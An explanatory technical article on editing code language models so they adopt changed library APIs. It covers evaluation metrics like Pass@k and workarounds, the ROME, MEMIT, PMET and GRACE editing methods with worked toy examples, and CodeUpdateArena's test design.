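# Editing code language models for changed library APIs: compiling, passing tests and using the new interface

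## What a library change demands of a code model

A code language model is a language model trained largely on source code, which programmers use to write, complete and repair programs. Much of its output consists of calls to libraries, which are ready-made collections of functions such as pandas (for tables of data) or NumPy (for numerical arrays). A library's application programming interface, or API, is the set of functions it offers, with their names, parameters and return values. Maintainers keep revising APIs, but the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change after training. Knowledge editing is meant to update the model with little computation. It alters a few weights, or attaches a small memory, so that the model's output changes on one matter and stays the same on everything else.

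Researchers first developed model editing for facts, such as the name of a country's president. These edits are easy to check by asking the model a question and reading its answer. An edit for a changed API is harder to check, because a program can be well formed and return every right answer without calling the changed function.

### Why the old calls persist

A code model learns to continue code the way its training data does. If most of that data computes a singular value decomposition with `torch.svd()`, the model will probably write that call, even though the maintainers of PyTorch, a deep learning library, have deprecated it (advised against it, ahead of removal) in favour of `torch.linalg.svd()`. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe two causes in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*. Sometimes all the training code predates the change, and sometimes it contains both forms and the newer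 one never fully displaces the older. DeepSeek-Coder, one of the models they edit, was trained on data collected before February 2023, so its weights cannot reflect pandas 3.0, which came out in January 2026. In earlier work that they cite, 37.4% of the API calls GPT-3.5 predicted were deprecated.

Retraining on recent code would help, but it takes a lot of compute, and libraries change between training runs. Chhetri, Siddique and Farooq (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, put the training of Code Llama at 1.4 million GPU hours. They count 834 deprecated or removed APIs between Android API levels 34 and 35, 200 in pandas between versions 1.0 and 1.5, and 104 in NumPy up to version 2.0. The NumPy count is consistent with the 2.0 migration guide, in which the maintainers report deprecating, removing or moving about 100 members of the main namespace.

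These counts combine deprecations with removals, but a deprecated function often still works. He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, took 830 deprecated classes, functions and methods from 33 Python libraries and ran one old call to each across successive releases. For 569 of them (68.6%), the old call still ran in the release that announced the deprecation. Some calls kept working even after the original code was gone, because maintainers had made the old name an alias for the new function. In the web framework Tornado, for example, `get_secure_cookie` is now an alias for `get_signed_cookie`. A model that writes such a call is out of date, but its code is correct for now and will pass tests run against the installed library.

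### Five kinds of change

In the revised version of their study, Chhetri and colleagues work with five kinds of library change, which differ considerably in how they affect existing code.

| Change | Example | What happens to an old call |
|---|---|---|
| Rename | `np.product` becomes `np.prod` | Fails, unless the old name survives as an alias |
| New optional parameter | `torch.cuda.device_count()` accepts an extra argument | Works as before |
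| New required parameter | `bin(n)` becomes `bin(n, prefix_required=True)` | Fails: an argument is missing |
| Reordered parameters | `shutil.move(src, dst)` becomes `shutil.move(dst, src)` | Runs with source and destination swapped, if the caller relied on position |
| Changed return type | `math.sqrt(n)` returns a tuple | The call succeeds; code that uses the result as a number fails |

The rename is a real change from NumPy 2.0, which removed `product` but only deprecated `trapz` in favour of `trapezoid`, so calls to `product` fail in that release while calls to `trapz` still work. The other four rows are changes invented by Chhetri and colleagues, though pandas 3.0 made real changes similar to some of them. According to pandas' *What's new in 3.0.0* (2026), a method that builds arrays from strings now requires the `dtype` argument, which breaks any call that left it out.

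Adding an optional parameter does not break old calls, because Python lets a caller omit any parameter that has a default value, as *PCART* (2024), a paper on repairing API calls automatically, points out. This makes an edit harder to score, since a model that has learned nothing about the new parameter still writes calls that work. Added parameters are not rare. Among the 139 replacements in which He and Xiao found exactly one type of parameter change, 64 had gained a positional parameter, and whether that broke old calls depended partly on whether the new parameter had a default.

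When a library reorders a function's parameters, whether a call breaks depends on how it passes its arguments. If `shutil.move` swapped `src` and `dst`, a call that names them, as in `shutil.move(src=a, dst=b)`, would still work as long as the names stayed the same. A positional call would try to move the destination onto the source, which may raise an error because no such file exists, or may silently overwrite something. Renaming a parameter instead breaks calls that name it but not positional ones, as happened when pandas renamed the `quantile` argument of `Rolling.quantile()` to `q`.

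A changed return type causes errors later still. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, reports that researchers rate type changes in Python as only medium in severity because the error appears when a program uses the value, not when it makes the call. In pandas 3.0, for example, `fillna()` with `inplace=True` returns the modified table instead of nothing, which doesn't affect code that ignored the return value. But programs nearly always use a square root immediately in arithmetic, so a change to its type would probably affect them.

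Estimates of how often each kind occurs are hard to reconcile. Chen, Bi and colleagues cite a Python study in which removals made up 96.4% of breaking changes, while *PCART* cites another, with a small sample, in which parameter changes caused 34 of 61. The five kinds also leave out changed default values, which the review treats as important. When the machine learning library scikit-learn changed the default for `gamma` in one of its classifiers, the accuracy of an unchanged program went from 0.05 to 0.82 without any error appearing.

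### One task, four answers

A library change can alter a function's return type. Chhetri and colleagues invented a change of this kind to `math.sqrt`, Python's square root function, so that no model could have seen it in training. The function now returns a tuple (a fixed sequence of values) with the root as its first element, so new code has to write `math.sqrt(n)[0]`. The task is to write a function that adds up the odd factors of a number n. For 45, these are 1, 3, 5, 9, 15 and 45, and the sum is 78.

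There is a quick way to do it. Factors come in pairs (1 × 45, 3 × 15, 5 × 9), and the smaller member of a pair never exceeds the square root of n, which for 45 is about 6.7. Trying the numbers from 1 to 6 is enough. A model that has not taken in the change would write this:

```python
import math

def sum_of_odd_factors(n):
    total = 0
    for d in range(1, int(math.sqrt(n)) + 1):
        if n % d == 0:
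            total += sum(f for f in {d, n // d} if f % 2)
    return total
```

Two other answers differ from it only in the line that opens the loop. In one of them the model has found the new form and lost two closing brackets:

```python
    for d in range(1, int(math.sqrt(n)[0] + 1:      # broken syntax
    for d in range(1, int(math.sqrt(n)[0]) + 1):    # correct new call
```

The remaining answer does without square roots and tries every odd number up to n:

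```python
def sum_of_odd_factors(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1, 2):
        if n % i == 0:
            total += i
    return total
```

Run with the changed `math.sqrt` in place, they score as follows.

| Answer | Parses | Passes the tests | Correctly uses the changed API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken syntax | no | no | no |
| Old call | yes | no | no |
| Brute-force loop | yes | yes | no |
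| Call with `[0]` | yes | yes | yes |

Each column has a name that is used below. *Syntactic success* means that the code parses as valid Python. *Functional success* means that it passes all the unit tests, small checks that run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. *Adoption* means that the code passes all the tests and correctly uses the changed API. Here, only the call with `[0]` does both. A *workaround*, such as the brute-force loop, passes all the tests without using the changed API. *Faulty adoption* means that the new API appears in code that does not behave correctly. The answer with the missing brackets is an example, since it contains the new call but cannot run.

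One of the edited models in the study wrote a loop of this kind for this task, and it passed the tests because the inputs were small. When n is a trillion, the square-root version needs a million steps, while the loop above needs half a trillion.

### What parsing establishes

Python's built-in function `compile()` translates source text into the instructions the interpreter executes. It rejects the answer with the missing brackets and accepts the other three, because it checks only the grammar of the text. It does not check whether the module `math` contains `sqrt`, how many arguments the function takes or what it returns. Errors of that kind appear only when the line runs. The old call then fails with a `TypeError` because `int()` receives a tuple.

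In Python, a wrong name also causes an error only at run time. NumPy's *NEP 52*, the design document for the version 2.0 clean-up, specifies that using a removed name raises an `AttributeError` that points to the replacement. Chhetri and colleagues show a model that had to write a function called `count_gpus_minus10` but named it `count_gpus_minus_10`. The code parsed, but the tests failed with a `NameError` because the function they called did not exist. In a statically typed language such as Java, the compiler would catch many of these mistakes before the program ran.

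So syntactic success is a low bar in Python, and an edited model can clear it without having learned anything about the new interface. A drop in syntactic success is more informative, because it means that the edit has damaged the model's ability to write Python of any sort. (The sandbox studies use a broader compile check, which also rejects calls that do not fit the changed interface, so their compile rates are not rates of syntactic success.)

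### What passing the tests establishes, and Pass@k

Unit tests became the usual measure of generated code with Chen, Tworek and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems. Until then, most researchers had compared the generated text with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues argued that any task has a vast number of correct programs, and that comparing text misses those that look different from the reference. Tests accept any program that produces the right result. When they scored Codex's answers with BLEU, a measure of textual overlap from machine translation, right and wrong answers received scores in much the same range.

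That tolerance of different solutions is useful when measuring general programming ability, but it is also a weakness when evaluating an API edit, where the aim is to check how the model solves the problem. The brute-force loop passes the functional tests without showing whether the edit worked.

Models also give different answers to the same request from one attempt to the next, so researchers draw several samples per problem and report Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes all the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues estimate it by drawing n samples, with n at least as large as k, and counting the number c that pass:

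Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k samples that contain only failures. The score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model produces five answers to the odd-factor task: the broken one, the old call twice, the brute-force loop and the call with `[0]`. Two pass, so n = 5 and c = 2.

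- For k = 1, three of the five samples fail, and Pass@1 = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.
- For k = 3, there are ten possible groups of three, and only one of them consists entirely of failures. Pass@3 = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.
- For k = 5, the only group is the whole set, which contains a success. Pass@5 = 1.0.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues show that computing the estimate directly from the success rate makes it biased. For a success rate of 0.4 and k = 3, this calculation gives 1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 0.784.

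The same five answers thus score anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0, depending on k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem. Chhetri and colleagues drew five and reported k = 1, 3 and 5, so their Pass@5 for a single problem can only be 0 or 1, and a model that succeeds once in five attempts scores the same as one that succeeds every time. Pass@5 reflects the results of a programmer who has the tests and is willing to try five versions, while Pass@1 is closer to what someone gets by accepting the first suggestion.

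Pass@k does not distinguish programs that use the new interface from programs that work around it, whatever the value of k. At k = 1, half of the 0.4 comes from the call with `[0]` and half from the loop that avoids that call. If another passing workaround replaced the program that uses the new interface, Pass@k would not change for any k.

### Three sets of problems

The choice of test problems matters as much as the scoring. An edit might only teach the model one memorised answer, or it might unintentionally affect everything the model writes. Chhetri and colleagues therefore use three disjoint sets of problems.

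*Reliability* is performance on the edited examples themselves, such as the odd-factor task if it supplied the example for the edit. *Generalization* is performance on new problems that need the same changed API, such as computing the distance between two points, where the model has to write `math.sqrt(...)[0]`. *Specificity* is performance on problems that do not involve the changed API, such as sorting a list of names. A model that has learned to put `[0]` after every mathematical function might do well on the first two measures, but it would also write `math.floor(x)[0]`, which crashes because `math.floor` still returns a plain number.

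The revised benchmark randomly splits the problems that use a given API, with a third going to the reliability set and two thirds to the generalization set, so that both cover the same functions with different tasks. The specificity set consists of problems that use rare APIs, supplemented with problems that use the most frequent ones. After filtering, the three sets contained 469, 647 and 924 problems.

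Of the three, generalization is closest to what a programmer would want from an edit, since the point of editing a model is to have it solve problems that the programmer hasn't already solved. Lin and colleagues use "generalization" differently, for performance on the same input rewritten in different syntax, and call performance on really different code "portability". Their "portability" is closer to generalization as defined here.

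## Editing methods designed for facts, 2020 to 2023

Chhetri and colleagues applied seven editing methods to API changes they had invented. Two of the methods are A-GRACE, a later variant of GRACE, and MALMEN, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. The other five, constrained fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT, PMET and GRACE, date from 2020 to 2023, when most work on editing was about short facts. Their designers made assumptions about facts that do not all hold for programs.

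### How researchers scored edits to facts

Papers on editing usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the model must supply the object, which is rarely longer than a few words. An edit changes the object, for example from Seattle to Paris.

In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) introduced the task of changing chosen facts in a model while keeping the rest. They averaged the model's accuracy on the changed facts and its accuracy on the unchanged ones. They worded the test questions differently from the training questions so that a model could not succeed by memorising a sentence.

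Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built a harder test set called CounterFact, with 21,919 records. Each edit in it teaches the model something false, which the model is unlikely to have picked up in training. They report three main scores:

- *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one.
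- The *paraphrase score* is the same share for reworded prompts.
- The *neighbourhood score* covers similar subjects that the edit should leave alone, such as other buildings in Seattle. It is the share of prompts for which the old, correct object is still the more probable of the two.

These correspond roughly to reliability, generalization and specificity. But the paraphrase score is a much easier test than generalization to new programming problems, because every paraphrase of the Space Needle question has the same answer, "Paris", while two problems that need the same changed function require different programs.

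Comparing two probabilities is also a lenient test. If an edited model gives Paris 3% and Seattle 2%, the edit counts as a success, although the model will nearly always write something else. Meng and colleagues require the new object to be the model's most probable answer on zsRE, an older set of questions and answers.

### Constrained fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a few new examples, but the model forgets other things. Zhu and colleagues first trained BERT-Base, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words, until it answered 50.5% of their questions correctly. They then changed 32 facts and trained only the last layer on them. Accuracy on the changed facts reached 82.5%, but accuracy on all the others fell to 1.1%.

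Ideally, training would stop the error on the unchanged facts from rising by more than a small amount. Checking this during training is expensive, because there are so many unchanged facts. Zhu and colleagues therefore limit how far the weights can move:

minimise the average loss on the new facts, subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ for the new ones and δ for a small number chosen in advance. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the target text. Zhu and colleagues got the most stable results with the L∞ norm, which is the largest change in any single weight. After each ordinary training step, the algorithm finds every weight that is more than δ from its original value and moves it back to that limit. If a weight starts at 0.30, δ is 0.01 and a step takes the weight to 0.33, the algorithm resets it to 0.31.

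With this limit, training the last layer gave 77.8% accuracy on the 32 changed facts and 43.4% on the rest, a far better balance between the two. The result depends on δ, because a very small δ leaves the old facts in place and a large one brings the forgetting back. Zhu and colleagues report results for the δ with the best average. Making more edits also lowered accuracy on the rest, to between 15% and 21% with 512 changed facts, depending on the layer. Mixing unchanged facts into the training data did not reliably help.

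Constrained fine-tuning needs only a text to train on, not a subject and an object, so it works on programs without adaptation. But limiting the size of the weight change does not determine what the model learns from the text. When Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, its efficacy was 99.1% but its paraphrase score was only 48.7%, so in about half the cases the new fact did not carry over to reworded prompts.

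### ROME

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one matrix in one layer. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector called its hidden state, and every layer adds to it in two ways. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Its first matrix, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a longer vector, and its second matrix, W, turns that vector into the update it adds to the hidden state.

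Meng and colleagues treat W as a key-value store. The vector entering W is a key that represents the subject, and the vector leaving it is a value that represents what the model has learned about that subject. They edit a fact by giving one key a new value.

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit using a procedure called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual prompts and recorded all the hidden states. Then they added random noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They kept the noise but restored one hidden state at a time to its recorded value. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward parts had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward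 parts in the middle layers recall facts as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

The edit then takes three steps.

1. *Find the key k\*.* The algorithm places the subject after 50 short random texts and averages the vectors that enter W at the subject's last token.
2. *Find the value v\*.* Gradient descent, the usual method of training by small corrections, searches for an output vector that makes the new object probable. A second term in the loss penalises changes in how the model continues the phrase "Space Needle is a", so that the building doesn't turn into something else. The weights stay fixed during this search.
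3. *Change the matrix.* The algorithm replaces W with a new matrix Ŵ:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of Λ is the gap between the new value and the layer's current output. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly. C records which keys are common, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text. Ŵ has the smallest squared error on the old keys and values of all the matrices that send k\* to v\*. The name comes from the change itself, which is a column multiplied by a row and therefore a matrix of rank one.

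Meng and colleagues tested several editing methods on CounterFact, making one edit at a time to GPT-2 XL, and only ROME did well on all three scores.

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Neighbourhood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning without a limit | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

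Fifteen volunteers compared passages written by edited models. They more often found ROME's passages consistent with the new fact than those from constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Teaching the model that the Space Needle is in Paris does not change its answer to a question about the famous landmark in Seattle.

### A toy edit

A two-dimensional example shows how an edit to one key affects others. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. The subject's key is (1, 0), and its new value is (0, 2).

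The layer currently returns (1, 0), so the gap is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2). The denominator is 1, and Λ is therefore (−1, 2). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) and adding the result to W gives

```
Ŵ  =  | 1  0 |  +  | -1  0 |  =  | 0  0 |
      | 0  1 |     |  2  0 |     | 2  1 |
```

The key (1, 0) now maps to (0, 2), as intended. The key (0, 1), which is at right angles to it, still maps to itself. But the similar key (0.8, 0.6), which used to map to itself, now maps to (0, 2.2). Its output has moved by (−0.8, 1.6), which is 80% of the change made for the edited key, because the dot product of the two keys is 0.8.

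This spill-over is useful if the similar key comes from another sentence about the Space Needle, because the edit has generalized, but harmful if the key comes from a sentence about another tower in Seattle, because the edit has damaged a correct fact. Similarly, in code, a change meant for `math.sqrt` should reach every task that calls `math.sqrt` without affecting `math.floor`.

The matrix C is meant to limit the damage to other keys' outputs. Suppose the sample text contains many keys close to (0.8, 0.6), so that C has rows (6.76, 4.32) and (4.32, 4.24). The edited matrix still sends (1, 0) to (0, 2), but the output for (0.8, 0.6) moves by only 19% of the full change, to about (0.61, 0.98). The output for a rarer key, (0, 1), which the first edit left unchanged, moves to about (1.02, −1.04). ROME therefore preserves the outputs for keys that are common in its sample at the expense of rarer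 ones. A sample of Wikipedia articles contains little Python, so the choice of sample probably matters a lot for a code model.

### MEMIT

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and its scores fall after dozens of edits in a row. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method designed to insert thousands of facts at once. MEMIT differs from ROME in how it computes the change to a matrix and in how many layers it changes.

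For a single layer, the change is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, side by side, and R contains the difference between the wanted value and the current output for each fact. C₀ represents the old keys, multiplied by a number that determines how strongly the edit protects them. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as versions of one objective, to preserve old associations while storing new ones. ROME requires an exact match to the new value, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error, which lets it handle many facts together.

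In the toy example, with C₀ as the identity, the new matrix has rows (0.5, 0) and (1, 1). The edited key (1, 0) maps to (0.5, 1), halfway between its old value and the requested one. Spill-over also halves, with (0.8, 0.6) mapping to (0.4, 1.4). Meng and colleagues think this partial update is probably why ROME handles rewording better when there are only a few edits.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, these are layers 3 to 8, chosen by causal tracing. The algorithm first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new object. It then edits the layers in order, starting at layer 3. The change to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap between the current hidden state at layer 8 and this target, the change to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 closes the rest. Each layer contributes a sixth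 if every change has exactly its intended effect. The algorithm recomputes the hidden states after each change, because changing one layer's matrix alters the inputs to all the layers above it.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had an efficacy of 98.9%, a paraphrase score of 88.6% and a neighbourhood score of 73.7%. The MEMIT paper lists kinds of knowledge that its triples do not cover, including mathematical and procedural knowledge. Much of what a programmer uses fits that description.

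### PMET

The hidden state at a given layer is the sum of the previous layer's hidden state, the attention output and the feed-forward output. MEMIT optimises this sum but then changes only feed-forward matrices. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) object in *PMET* that the optimisation target therefore includes information the feed-forward part does not need to store.

At the last layer to be edited, PMET adds one adjustable vector to the attention output and a separate one to the feed-forward output. It tunes both by gradient descent until the model produces the new object. PMET then discards the attention vector and uses only the tuned feed-forward output as the target for the new weights. From there it follows MEMIT's procedure.

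Li and colleagues justify leaving attention alone with measurements on 1,209 factual statements in GPT-J. The feed-forward parts changed the hidden state less and less after layer 15, while attention kept changing it throughout. They infer that attention holds general patterns for extracting knowledge and few facts. That argument is indirect, but a direct test also favours leaving attention alone. When they edited the attention weights too, the paraphrase score rose by 0.7 points after 10,000 edits, but the neighbourhood score fell by 2.8. It is less clear why the discarded vector should help, since the search for the new object relied on it. In their tests, removing it from the search lowered the paraphrase score by 3.8 points at 10,000 edits but raised it slightly at 1,000.

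PMET also spreads the edit differently, dividing the remaining gap by the square root of MEMIT's divisor. Over six layers, if each layer closes its full share, the lowest closes 41% of the original gap, the next 26%, and the top one 2%. This loses less of the edit along the way but changes the weights more. When PMET used MEMIT's even spread instead, its paraphrase score dropped from 92.8% to 78.4% and its neighbourhood score rose from 71.4% to 77.3%.

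After 10,000 edits, the standard form of PMET scored about four points higher than MEMIT on paraphrases and about two points lower on neighbouring subjects. Li and colleagues do not think either method gives the model knowledge it can reason with. They warn that after an edit that made Rishi Sunak prime minister of the UK, a model might still write that the prime minister is British, not Indian.

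### GRACE

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) leaves all the model's weights unchanged and adds a small memory, called a codebook, to one layer. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is a hidden state recorded when the model made a mistake, and the value is used in its place.

When a new input reaches this layer, GRACE measures the distance from the input's hidden state to the nearest key. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer works as before. In a model that writes text, GRACE makes this replacement only at the last token of the prompt. GRACE computes the value with 100 steps of gradient descent, adjusting it until the model gives the desired answer.

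In the toy example, GRACE stores the key (1, 0) with value (0, 2) and radius 0.5. The similar key (0.8, 0.6) is 0.63 away, outside the radius, so its output doesn't change. GRACE takes its keys from a different point in the layer than ROME does, but the geometry is the same.

| Key | Before the edit | ROME | MEMIT, one layer | GRACE, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 2) |
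| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 2.2) | (0.4, 1.4) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With a radius of 0.7, the similar key would fall inside, and the layer would return exactly (0, 2) for it. An input gets the whole edit or none of it, whereas under ROME the effect grows with the overlap between keys. A small radius protects other inputs, but the edit may not reach even a reworded version of the same request.

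GRACE adjusts the radii as edits arrive. A new edit that is far from all existing keys gets its own entry with a standard radius. If the edit is close to an existing key and has the same target answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius to include it. If it is close but has a different answer, GRACE adds a new key and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys. In the example, a new edit at (0.8, 0.6) with a different answer would shrink both radii to 0.32.

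How much this saves depends on how often answers repeat. GRACE needed 137 keys for 1,000 edits to a question-answering model, because many questions shared an answer. In another experiment, Hartvigsen and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to produce corrected versions of 1,392 sentences from biographies invented by GPT-3. This took 1,341 keys, nearly one per edit, because each sentence was unique.

As with the biographies, two tasks that call `math.sqrt` have different solutions, so GRACE would treat them as different answers even though the API change is the same. If the two tasks' hidden states were close together, the second edit would narrow the range of inputs that the first applies to.

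With GRACE, removing an entry undoes an edit completely. The edited model took only about a third longer to run in Hartvigsen and colleagues' test. GRACE also largely preserves the model's behavior on unrelated inputs, as expected, since its edits apply only within set radii.

### Does causal tracing show where to edit?

ROME, MEMIT and PMET are called locate-then-edit methods because their designers look for the layers that hold a fact and then rewrite weights there. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues found that edits were on average most successful in the middle layers that causal tracing had picked out. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing results also predict where edits succeed for individual facts.

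They took 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a range of layers, which is how much of the right answer's probability came back when they restored the states around that layer. They then used ROME to edit the fact at each of those layers separately. They scored each edit by the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise, so an edit that lifts it from 10% to 91% scores 0.9.

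The tracing effect, which is meant to show where a model stores a fact, barely helped predict how well an edit would score. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

There is reason to be careful with the 94.7%, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation to explain among the others. But they got similar results with scores for paraphrases and for neighbouring subjects, and with MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning. Across all of these and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers can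 store any given fact, so an edit in one layer can override what the model has stored in another.

Causal tracing helped identify the best token to edit, the last one of the subject, but it is not a good guide to which layer to edit. The choice of layer does matter, so for a code model it is sensible to try edits at several layers and compare the results. Hase and colleagues used only short English prompts about facts and caution that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently, so their result does not settle where an API edit should go.

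### From a short object to a whole program

Researchers disagree about whether these methods suit code. Chhetri and colleagues applied ROME, MEMIT and PMET to three code models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already done so in *Model Editing for LLMs4Code*, though they found that most editing methods did worse on code models than on general ones. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), which presents a rival method, calls locate-then-edit methods such as MEMIT "fundamentally inapplicable" to code because they encode single factual vectors. This is too strong, since the methods can be run on code models, but the objection identifies a real difficulty, which begins with the choice of key.

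ROME requires the last token of a subject. The subject is easy to find in "The Space Needle is in the city of", but a request for a function that adds up the odd factors of a number does not mention `math.sqrt`, which appears only in the answer, if at all. Whoever applies ROME therefore has to pick a token by convention. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, handles a similar problem by using the last token of the phrase that describes an action, along with an editing toolkit's default layer.

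The convention affects how well the edit generalizes. If the key represents the odd-factor task, the edit ties the new call to odd factors. A request for the distance between two points also needs `math.sqrt`, but its key may be very different, in which case the edit would hardly change the model's answer. The model would then do well on reliability and poorly on generalization, even if every step of the method worked as designed.

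The target is also much longer, because Chhetri and colleagues use the complete modified solution as the text that the edited model should produce. The solution for the odd-factor task has about 200 characters, and the API change is three of them, `[0]`. Training also rewards the model for reproducing the rest of the solution, including variable names, the order of the lines and other choices unrelated to the change.

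ROME has to fit all of this into one vector at one token. According to *AnyEdit* (2025), the influence of such a change can fade over a long output, and edits worked less well in its experiments as the target grew. *AnyEdit* gives 100 tokens as an example of a long target, and many ordinary functions are longer than that. GRACE also acts on one token, but it improved the prediction of whole sentences in the biography experiment. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, fell from 132.7 to 7.1 on the corrected sentences. But in this measure the model predicts each token after seeing the correct earlier ones, so a low value does not guarantee that it would write the sentence unaided.

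Teacher forcing weakens many evaluations of edits. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the evaluator using this technique gives the model the question together with the correct answer and checks its prediction at every position. A mistake at one token therefore doesn't affect the next, whereas in normal use the model continues from its own output and one mistake can lead to others. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method scored lower without teacher forcing, and the weaker methods dropped the most. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that edits that change the weights heavily often look good under teacher forcing but much worse without it.

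For an answer of one or two tokens, the difference is usually small. For a program, teacher forcing can hide whether the model uses the API as the edit intended. If the reference solution contains `math.sqrt(n)[0]`, the model receives `math.sqrt(n)` and only has to predict `[0]`. An edited model might pass this check every time but never call `math.sqrt` when it writes the function itself.

The opposite error is also possible, because any comparison with a reference text penalises correct programs that look different from it. A model that uses the new call correctly but names its variables differently would get a lower score.

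## Running each answer against the old and the new library: CodeUpdateArena, from 2024

*CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) runs the unit tests twice on every program, once with the changed function installed and once with the original, to filter out workarounds. A program counts as a success only if it passes with the changed function and fails with the original, which suggests that it depends on the change.

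### How GPT-4 wrote the updates and the problems

CodeUpdateArena contains 670 programming problems for 161 invented updates to 54 functions from seven Python packages, including `math`, NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. Liu and colleagues invented the updates because developers would probably train the next generation of models on real ones. They accept that this makes the benchmark less realistic.

CodeUpdateArena sorts updates into 17 types by what changes (the function, an argument or the output) and how. For example, adding an argument and renaming one are separate types. It leaves out deprecations, on the grounds that making a model forget something takes different techniques. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover cases like the move from `torch.svd()` to `torch.linalg.svd()`, where the model has to stop using an old function.

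OpenAI's GPT-4 did most of the writing, and Liu and colleagues filtered the results as they went.

1. *Describing the update.* GPT-4 received a function's name and documentation and a type of update. It wrote a one-sentence description, the new signature (the function's name and parameters), a docstring (the documentation stored with a function) and a reason for the change.
2. *Implementing it.* GPT-4 wrote ten unit tests and then the new function, usually as a wrapper around the old one. Liu and colleagues accepted the function if it passed at least 70% of the tests and more of them than the original did. About 41% of the descriptions led to an accepted function.
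3. *Checking by hand.* Liu and colleagues removed duplicates and trivial updates, which made up roughly half of what they examined.
4. *Writing the problems.* For each update, GPT-4 wrote realistic tasks, tests for them and a reference solution that uses the new function. Liu and colleagues discarded tests that the reference solution failed, having found that the tests were nearly always the part at fault. They also removed 134 problems whose solutions were too similar to others, and every update with fewer than three valid problems.

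CodeUpdateArena gives a return type that changes from a list to a tuple as an example of a trivial update. The change that Chhetri and colleagues later invented, in which `math.sqrt` returns a tuple instead of a number, is not much bigger, so CodeUpdateArena may contain few changes of that sort.

One of the updates adds an `inverse` parameter to `math.pow`, which raises a number to a power. With `inverse=True`, the function returns 1/xʸ instead of xʸ. The default is `False`, so old calls work as before. In one problem for this update, a property investor needs the present value of future income, given by 1/(1 + r)ⁿ for an interest rate r and n periods. At 10% over three periods, this is 1/1.331, or about 0.751.

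### Two runs for every program

There are several ways to write the line that returns this value, and the two runs treat them differently.

| Returned value | Tests with the new `math.pow` | Tests with the old `math.pow` | Counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| `math.pow(1 + r, n, inverse=True)` | pass | fail | yes |
| `1 / math.pow(1 + r, n)` | pass | pass | no |
| `1 / (1 + r) ** n` | pass | pass | no |
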